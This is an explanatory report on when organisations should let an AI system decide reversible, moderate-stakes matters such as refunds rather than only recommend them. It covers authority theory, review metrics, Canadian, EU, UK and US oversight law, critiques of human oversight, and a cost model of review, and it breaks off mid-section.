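# Human Review versus AI Decision Authority in Complex, Reversible, Moderate-Stakes Decisions

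## What changes when an AI system decides instead of recommending

Decision authority is the power to make a choice take effect without anyone else's approval. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to handle refunds, prices, account suspensions, small loans or inspection schedules have to choose who holds it. A company can have an AI system recommend and require a person to decide before anything happens (human-in-the-loop augmentation). Or it can let the system decide and have people correct its mistakes afterwards, on appeal or after an audit. The same software, with the same error rate, can run under either arrangement. The arrangements differ in when a person looks at the case, how much work it takes to change the result, and what happens if nobody acts.

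Letting an AI system act directly can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and how easily they can be undone, and it removes a chance to review the action beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about much larger risks, but it holds for small decisions too. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) lists proposing, recommending, executing, approving, stopping and escalating among the acts that an organisation may permit separately. For example, a shop could allow its system to pay refunds but not to refuse them.

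The field's terms for human oversight are not settled. In the taxonomy of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for nearly the opposite case, in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, and calls the advisory arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a product has a human in the loop unless they also know what happens when that person does not respond.

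### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a $200 refund because a pair of headphones never arrived, but the carrier recorded a delivery. The shop's AI system compares the order, the carrier's record and the customer's earlier claims, and outputs a refusal.

If the system only advises, a clerk reads the recommendation and decides. The customer gets neither a refund nor a refusal until the clerk acts, so neglected cases build up into a visible backlog. A clerk who signs a wrong refusal is accountable to the shop for it, even if the system proposed it.

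The shop can reverse the default so that the system posts notice of a refusal, which goes out at six the next evening unless a clerk stops it. A clerk can still review the case before the decision, but the refusal goes out whether the clerk studied the file and agreed or was off sick. Responsibility for a mistake is also harder to assign, because the clerk had the right to object, but the manager set the deadline and caseload that determined whether the clerk could use it.

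Under an appeals arrangement, the refusal reaches the customer within seconds and stands unless the customer contests it. The customer, rather than the shop's staff, has to start a review, and some people with good claims will not bother over 200 dollars. Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, because a customer who wrongly receives the money has no reason to complain. The team that runs the system is responsible for the original error, and the appeals clerk is responsible for how the appeal is handled.

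Under routing, the system settles the claims that score as clear and holds the rest until a clerk decides them. A mistaken refusal with a high confidence score never reaches a person, so whoever set the threshold for "clear" is responsible for errors in the claims that no clerk reviewed. The threshold can also depend on factors other than confidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends individual approval above a set value or where the people affected are vulnerable. Many systems combine these arrangements, for instance by routing unclear claims to staff and allowing appeals against automatic refusals.

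Towards the customer, the shop will normally have to answer in all four cases, since software cannot pay damages.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A clerk with an approval button has formal authority but may not have real authority.

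In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at the outset. The subordinate learns the payoffs with probability e and proposes his favourite project. The superior learns them with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she is not, she accepts the proposal, which is worth αB to her on average; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferred project serves her. Her expected payoff is

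E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Rubber-stamping falls between recommending and deciding. A superior who hasn't formed her own view of a case approves the subordinate's proposal because an alternative chosen blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority. If an AI system takes the subordinate's place and a clerk forms an independent view of only one file in ten, the system decides the other nine, even if the clerk is formally responsible for all ten.

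In the model, the superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B, so it grows with the stake and shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more reliable. For an accurate refund system, αe is close to one, so she gains little by opening the file. If α is high enough, she approves without checking at all. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior who oversees too many activities loses control of them and endorses many poor projects, and that she investigates urgent decisions less thoroughly.

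Their paper also covers the appeals arrangement, under the name "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior may later evaluate the result and stop it at a cost. She overrules him only when the loss exceeds that cost, so small errors stand even when she finds them.

The analogy with AI is limited because software does not lose motivation when it expects to be overruled. In the 1997 model, the main reason to hand over authority is that a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him stops looking for good projects. With AI, the effort at risk is the person's, and *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds the model around that effort. In the new model, the AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E and without effort. A human worker has to spend effort to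 learn anything. He gains b if his own favourite option goes ahead and βb, with β no greater than one, if the AI's option does. His return on extra effort is (1 − Eβ)b when he holds the decision and (1 − E)b when the AI holds it.

The worker tries at least as hard with the final say as without it, and in both cases tries less as the AI improves. Suppose b = 1, β = 0.5, the AI finds the answer 80% of the time, and the cost of effort is half its square. The worker then learns the facts in 60% of cases if he has the final say and in 20% if he does not. These figures only illustrate the formula. Athey and colleagues present a theoretical model without data, and their worker has a personal interest in the outcome, which a refund clerk may not have.

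### Levels of automation

"The AI recommends and a person decides" can describe very different jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The framework separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. In the refund case, software might fetch the carrier's record, estimate the chance that the claim is false, select "refuse", and send the message. A shop can automate the fetching completely and leave the estimate and the choice to the clerk.

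The framework uses a ten-step scale for the choice itself. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides and acts without regard to the person. In the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. One step up, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and one step above that, it acts and then informs the person. Three of the refund arrangements match these adjacent steps. If the person doesn't respond, no decision is made at the lowest of these steps, but the refund is refused at the other two.

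Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, apply the stages to present-day decision aids. They argue that designers often automate a person's judgment when they mean to support it. A tool that opens with a recommendation has already done the analysis and made the choice, so the person works backwards from the answer, in effect as a passive supervisor. Tools that lay out evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one leave the choice with the person. Others ask for the person's judgment before showing the AI's, but Holmberg and colleagues point out that the person must still make sense of a separate analysis afterwards. Their argument is conceptual and draws on earlier studies, without new measurements.

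### How control moves while the right stays put

An organisation can shift real authority to an AI system without changing anyone's formal powers. The most direct way is to let the system's recommendations take effect by default unless a clerk objects. The system then decides every file that a clerk does not reach.

Time limits work more gradually. A clerk who must clear 200 files in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and reading one customer's correspondence may take longer than that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that decays into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure keep delegating more. It recommends that teams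 count review time as planned work and attach no stigma to taking tasks back from the AI.

Disagreeing with a recommendation also often takes more effort than accepting it. A single click confirms it, while a different answer requires a written justification and perhaps a supervisor's signature, so a clerk with a mild doubt will tend to confirm. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to require a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and to audit a sample of the agreements. This evens out the effort, but it slows every case, and a clerk in a hurry can paste the same sentence into each file.

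People can also lose control over a decision when nothing in the workflow prevents them from exercising it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that a system can redistribute a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while the person remains responsible for the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Adding an explanation or confidence score to the recommendation is not enough on its own, since such additions have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

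A clerk who lacks the time or means to disagree may still be held responsible for results they could not influence. Aghion and Tirole noted a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of the conditions that give a superior real control, so that a director or parent company with few activities to oversee bears more liability than one with many. By that reasoning, responsibility at the refund desk would depend on the clerk's caseload, not only on whose name is on the approval.

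### Complex, reversible, moderate stakes

Refund disputes belong to a middle class of decisions defined by three conditions. The first is complexity. A decision is complex if no simple rule gives the right answer in nearly all cases, so someone or something has to weigh the facts. A refund decision is simple if the customer cancelled the order before dispatch, but complex if the carrier says it delivered the parcel. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) relates complexity to the number of steps in a task and the sophistication of the reasoning, and distinguishes it from criticality, which is how severe the consequences of failure would be.

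Stakes are moderate if an error causes real but limited harm, such as lost money, delay or lost access, but no lasting harm to life, liberty or livelihood. A decision is reversible if undoing it takes little money and effort, and leaves little harm, relative to what was at stake. Both conditions matter because people who say "we can always change it back" usually mean only that they can change the database entry. Canada's federal rules sort automated decisions into impact levels partly by how reversible and long-lasting their effects are.

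A marketplace might suspend a seller's account on suspicion of counterfeit goods and restore it three weeks later. Even though the decision has been fully reversed, the seller has lost three weeks of sales, may hold stock bought on credit, and may rank lower in search results. This harm is moderate and largely reversible for someone who sells old books at weekends, but it is close to a loss of livelihood for a family that lives on the shop's income. The marketplace's system may have no data to distinguish the two.

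A stopped benefit payment is even harder to reverse. The agency can repay the full amount, but back pay does not cancel an eviction or the interest on an emergency loan. How reversible the decision is depends on how long the correction takes and what the claimant has to live on until then. An agency can protect claimants from the delay by continuing to pay them while they contest the decision, though it may not recover any money it overpays.

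Scale also complicates the definitions of "moderate-stakes" and "reversible." Wrongly refusing someone 200 dollars causes a moderate loss, but a system that repeats the error 10,000 times before anyone notices has withheld two million dollars, mostly from people who will never learn that others had the same problem. An error can be reversed only if somebody finds it, so reversibility depends partly on the arrangements for finding errors.

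### Measuring what a reviewer adds

The most common statistic about human review is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It does not measure whether the changes were improvements. The catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, comes closer to measuring this. Teams that follow *HAIF* would record false acceptances, the wrong outputs that reviewers let through. As a share of all wrong outputs, false acceptances equal one minus the catch rate.

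Imagine two teams that each review 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers put right | 50 | 20 |
| Right answers made wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors after review | 80 | 140 |

The teams have the same override rate, but Team A removes a fifth of the errors, while Team B adds 40 to the original 100. Even the catch rate is incomplete, because it omits the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

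Team A and the AI together are right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. If the clerks alone would be right 85% of the time, the pair shows complementarity, which means it does better than either would alone. If the clerks alone would be right 95% of the time, the pair still beats the AI, but the shop would have fewer errors if it switched the AI off. Complementarity usually requires some difference between the reviewer and the system. The most obvious is private information, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system lacks. For example, a clerk might know that one driver has been marking parcels as delivered while still at the depot.

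Reviewers can also accept a machine's suggestion despite having contrary evidence in view, which is called automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an early demonstration in simulated cockpit tasks. Student volunteers made errors about 65% of the time when a computer gave them deliberately false prompts, even though their flight instruments contradicted the prompts. The volunteers were not working pilots, and deliberately false prompts differ from the occasional errors of a mostly reliable system, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate at a refund desk. A low catch rate does not prove automation bias either, because the clerk may have had only the recommendation to go on.

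A low override rate can mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of who has real authority, but warned that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, because subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. Something similar can happen with software. If engineers retrain a refund system on the clerks' past corrections, overrides will fall because the recommendations already reflect the clerks' judgment.

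The value of human review depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. A log of recommendations and final decisions shows which results a person changed, but it seldom shows which answer was right. For example, a shop that rejects a customer's claim that headphones never arrived may never find out whether they did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that tasks whose results are hard to verify require either great trust or expensive oversight.

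Simple comparisons between human reviewers and AI systems also mislead. When clerks receive the difficult files, their error rate may exceed the system's even if they handle every one of those files better than the system would have. Having a reviewer can also change the recommendations, if engineers release a weaker system because they expect someone to check it. The most direct remedy is to randomly assign cases either to human review or to the AI's decision alone, then establish the right answer for both groups by the same method.

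## What laws and official rules accept as a human decision

Most laws on automated decisions base an organisation's duties on whether a person took part and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Hardly any require evidence that the person improved the result.

### Canada ties human involvement to impact

Canada's federal government sorts automated decision systems by impact before they go live, and the impact level determines whether an official has to make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, requires departments to complete and publish a questionnaire for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up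 to 169 points, and 41 about the department's precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels.

| Level | Score | Impact | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person |
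| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A person |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions (62 of 77) deducts 15% from its system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to just under 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. The department may then let the system decide alone, although a mistake would harm the person affected as much as before. Some of the precautions that earn points, such as audit trails and a process for challenging decisions, do make errors easier to find and undo.

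Two of the 20 questions on impact cover reversibility and duration. As worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), they have a department state whether the impacts of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and whether they will probably be brief or last for months, years or forever. The first question is about impacts, so a benefits agency could not honestly answer "reversible" just because it can pay the arrears later.

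These two answers add little to the score, however. All 20 impact questions together are worth 52 points, 31% of the maximum, so a system that got the worst answer on every one and scored nothing elsewhere would reach only Level II. The questions about data are worth more, up to 55 points. Under the instructions, departments are also supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing how long a harm lasts can lower the level.

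Before 2025, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, it required human intervention at specific points in the process and a human final decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the directive was amended on 24 June 2025. A draft of the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between the levels. Under the draft, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at Levels I and II, and would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV. Departments would also have to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. The adopted directive is numbered differently from the draft, and its wording of these additions may also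 differ.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive even to systems that only show an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, so a department cannot avoid the directive by keeping an official in charge. The directive does not cover software that applies fixed legal criteria, such as a minimum age. It also does not apply to private companies or some public bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

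### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside this rule. Rödl's *France* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes decisions covered by the rule as prohibited by default and counts loan approvals among them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

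The rule gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which "the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, the Dutch authority's own guidance, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs.

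The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already applied this reasoning to suspended accounts in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act. For full-time drivers, deactivation is close to losing their livelihood, so the stakes were higher than in most account suspensions.

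Identifying who made a decision is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

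The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused consumers with an insufficient score. They also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have rights only against the bank, even though only the agency could explain the score.

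The court set no percentage for "strongly". Most naturally read, the ruling treats a score as the decision when a poor score normally leads to a refusal, whatever else is in the file. An agency has a better argument that its scores only inform its clients' decisions if those clients also check income and bank statements and often lend despite a poor score. But neither a high rate of agreement with the score nor a low override rate shows that a bank's staff failed to think about the applications.

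An ordinary refund decision probably falls outside Article 22 unless a refusal significantly affects the customer. However, a small sum does not by itself put a decision outside the article. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the same court decided in 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in that position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess them.

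### British and Californian tests of involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, requires a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it, and that routinely approving recommendations is not enough.

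Companies that fail the British test face lighter consequences than they would in the EU. They may generally automate a decision if they tell people about it, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The exception is decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore accepts correction after the decision in many cases where EU law starts by prohibiting automation.

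California's privacy agency set out a more detailed test in regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

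If nobody meets the test, the business has to notify consumers and normally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. The final version is narrower and leaves out many systems that only advise.

Suppose a loan officer receives a score and a recommendation to refuse a small loan. She knows what the score means and has the authority to change the result, but she has 60 seconds and reads only the score. She would fail California's test, and probably the British and European ones. If her employer gives her ten minutes and the applicant's bank statements, and she reads them, she has a good chance of passing all three. She would still pass if she never noticed a wrong refusal, because the tests concern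 her authority, knowledge and conduct, and don't require her to catch errors.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

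Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each ordinary decision. A lender could let a system decide and have trained staff monitor it, as far as Article 22 of the GDPR allows. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing consumers' creditworthiness, screening job applicants and judging eligibility for essential public benefits, but not deciding refunds or setting a shop's prices.

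The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June, and the National Law Review reported that the law entered into force on 27 July.

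In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to comply with the Act or who the human overseer is supposed to be. Article 26 does describe the overseer's qualifications, so that part of the complaint goes too far. The complaint about compliance is stronger, because the Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

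A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers many account suspensions and requires human involvement at the appeal stage. A platform may suspend an account automatically, but it must offer an internal complaints system. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. This requirement protects only users who complain, and small companies are largely exempt.

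### Systems that may approve but not refuse

Several American states require a human decision on health insurance coverage only when the insurer refuses it. The stakes in these cases are often higher than in a refund dispute. Arizona's HB 2175, which was signed in 2025 and took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Approvals need no such review, so an insurer can leave them to software.

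The requirement for individual review is a response to a known practice. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented this.

The argument for one-sided rules, which require a doctor to review refusals but not approvals, is that a wrong refusal harms the patient, who then has to fight for a correction, whereas an insurer that wrongly approves a treatment loses its own money and can correct its own system. These rules also save work. If a system would approve 800 of 1,000 requests and refuse 200, doctors have to read only the 200.

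California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, forbids insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. If the law didn't cover delays, an insurer could let its system hold a request indefinitely without formally refusing it.

One-sided rules suit refunds well, since a wrong payment costs the shop a known sum. They suit loans less well, because a wrong approval also harms a borrower who cannot repay. They do not work where approving one person means refusing another, as with a fixed number of grants. Even for refusals, a reviewer who sees only the files the system marked for rejection may come to expect that each one should be rejected.

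### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

People can want a human decision even if it would be no more accurate, partly because a human can be held responsible for it. An official can explain a choice, answer questions about it and face discipline, whereas software can do none of this in a way that matters to the person refused. The argument is weaker if the official had no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure despite having had little power over the system, which protects the system and its makers.

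Another reason is the chance to be heard. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to face purely automated decisions without having their views taken into account. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, students were given a performance goal. Some could comment before it was set, others only afterwards, when their comments could no longer change it, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say. An appeal may therefore partly satisfy the wish to be heard, though less than a hearing before the decision would. The study involved students and work goals, so it is only suggestive about customers or benefit claimants.

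The third is individual treatment. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), connects it with the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits rather than generalise from earlier cases. A refund system can distinguish customers only by the features in its data, while a clerk can decide that an unusual fact matters, for example that a claimant with many past refunds lives in a building where parcels are often stolen. This discretion also lets clerks treat similar customers differently or act on prejudice, so individual treatment can conflict with consistency.

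In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that these interests justify a general right to human judgment. He argues that human decisions can also be opaque and biased, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better. His objection is strongest for routine, moderate-stakes decisions, where a customer may value a quick and correct refund more than a brief conversation with a clerk. It is weaker where the decision carries blame, as in an accusation of fraud, because the accused has a stronger interest in answering it.

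Surveys show that many people object to letting AI make decisions, but their objections vary with the task. In a 2022 survey of about 11,000 American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 41% opposed letting it review applications. Many people therefore seem to mind AI less when it advises than when it decides. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) compared people's reactions to written scenarios in which either a manager or an algorithm made the same workplace decision. Participants judged the algorithm about as fair as the manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people.

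*In AI We Trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) found more favourable views of automation. It surveyed 958 Dutch adults, who often rated AI decisions in specific scenarios as highly as those of human experts, or higher, despite general worries about the technology. All three studies used hypothetical decisions. They did not include people with a rejected refund or a suspended account, who might accept a longer wait for a human decision or might want the quickest correction.

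### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies, including bans on solely automated decisions and requirements for meaningful human input, and concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendation, and their overrides often fail to improve decisions or remove bias.

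The second step of his argument concerns legitimacy. If a policy treats the reviewer as the safeguard, an agency can defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the person who checks it. Having a reviewer then makes the system easier to adopt without making it safer, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject the system.

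His argument depends on the claims that reviewers perform badly and that their presence makes other people less careful. These claims can be tested separately. Much of his evidence for the first came from laboratory experiments and high-stakes public decisions such as bail, so it may not apply to a refund clerk with good information and enough time. He supports the second with reasons and examples, but does not measure how many faulty systems agencies would have rejected without an oversight rule.

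Some later authors accept much of his diagnosis but try to repair oversight instead of giving up on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. Most laws provide for the first two, at least formally. Fatigue and boredom threaten self-control, and a manager who rewards speed can undermine the overseer's intentions.

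Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), proposes that organisations plan for overseers who may lack competence or have bad incentives. His remedies include limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny of the overseers. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that without it oversight may even worsen the effects on the people concerned. These proposals come close to Green's demand for evidence, but they keep the human reviewer.

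Defenders of human decisions can also reply that Green's criticism mainly concerns the quality of outcomes, and that a reviewer who does not improve accuracy may still hear a claimant and answer for the result. This defense applies only to reviewers who do those things. A clerk who approves a refusal without reading the customer's letter has not heard the customer, and the time pressure that makes reviewers catch fewer errors also removes most of the other benefits of human review.

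Canada's directive contains elements of both approaches. From Level II up, a department must have qualified experts review the system before launch and must publish the review or a summary of it. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* defines who qualifies. This puts some of the scrutiny on the decision to automate, as Green recommends. But the department fills in its own questionnaire, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision whether or not anyone has tested the officials who will make it.

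## Theory: when a human check is worth its cost

A reviewer corrects some of an AI system's errors and adds some new ones. A human check is therefore worth having only if the harm prevented by the corrections outweighs both the harm from the new errors and the time the check takes.

### The value of one review

Let e be the AI's error rate, s the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. An error costs L and a review costs c. In any one case, the reviewer corrects an error with probability es and creates one with probability (1 − e)f, so the expected gain from a review is

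L[es − (1 − e)f] − c.

Leaving aside the time and money it takes, review improves decisions only if s/f exceeds (1 − e)/e. Here s/f is how many times as likely the reviewer is to change a wrong answer as a right one, and (1 − e)/e is the number of right answers the system gives for every wrong one. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is wrong once in 100, more than 99 times as likely.

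In the example of the disputed $200 refund, a clerk earning $30 an hour spends three minutes on each recommendation, which costs $1.50. The clerk catches 60% of wrong recommendations and overrides 2% of right ones. These figures are illustrative, but the laboratory experiments in the next section measured catch rates.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Gain per case before cost | Gain per case after cost |
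|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 19.8 | −$2.76 | −$4.26 |
| 3% | 18 | 19.4 | −$0.28 | −$1.78 |
| 5% | 30 | 19 | $2.20 | $0.70 |
| 10% | 60 | 18 | $8.40 | $6.90 |

The same clerk helps the shop when the system is wrong 5% of the time and harms it when the system is wrong 1% of the time, because a more accurate system leaves the clerk fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change by mistake. At a 1% error rate, fewer than a quarter of the clerk's changes are improvements.

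Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate above which review is worth its cost, (f + c/L)/(s + f). This threshold is 15.3% for a $20 refund, 4.4% for a $200 refund and 3.3% for a $2,000 refund. It never falls below f/(s + f), here 3.2%, and when the error rate is lower than that, review does more harm as the sum at stake grows. This is a problem for rules such as Canada's, which require a human decision because the impact is high. Such rules make more sense if officials take greater care when more is at stake, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, so that s rises or f falls.

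Wrong overrides have a large effect because most recommendations are right. At a 5% error rate, lowering f by one percentage point is worth $1.90 a case, as much as raising s by 19 points. A shop that rewards its clerks only for catching errors could therefore end up with more errors than before.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives the same condition in another form. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the output is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. In the refund example, r is 3.9% when the system is wrong 5% of the time and 2.4% when it is wrong 1% of the time, so a shop that upgrades its system has to measure r again.

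*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even if people check every output, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when software copies figures from a form. When the work depends on judgment, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool saves little effort. Complex decisions tend to depend on judgment. To check a disputed delivery properly, for example, a clerk has to read the same correspondence and carrier's records as a clerk who decides the case from scratch.

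Shortening reviews makes them cheaper but may reduce their net gain. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $5, catches 90% of errors and makes 1% of right answers wrong. At a 5% error rate, it gains $7.10 before its cost and $2.10 after, three times the net gain from the three-minute review.

Instead of paying for review, an organisation could spend the money on a better system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models. In one comparison, a weaker model wrote drafts for an AI reviewer to check, while a stronger model worked alone. No errors got through under either arrangement, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The comparison covered only 20 packets of work and does not show how a human reviewer would have performed.

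### When people can correct the mistake later

So far each error has cost the full $200. Now suppose that people later correct a share q of errors, and that each corrected error still leaves a loss k from the delay and the work of fixing it. The average loss from an error is then (1 − q)L + qk, which replaces L in the formula.

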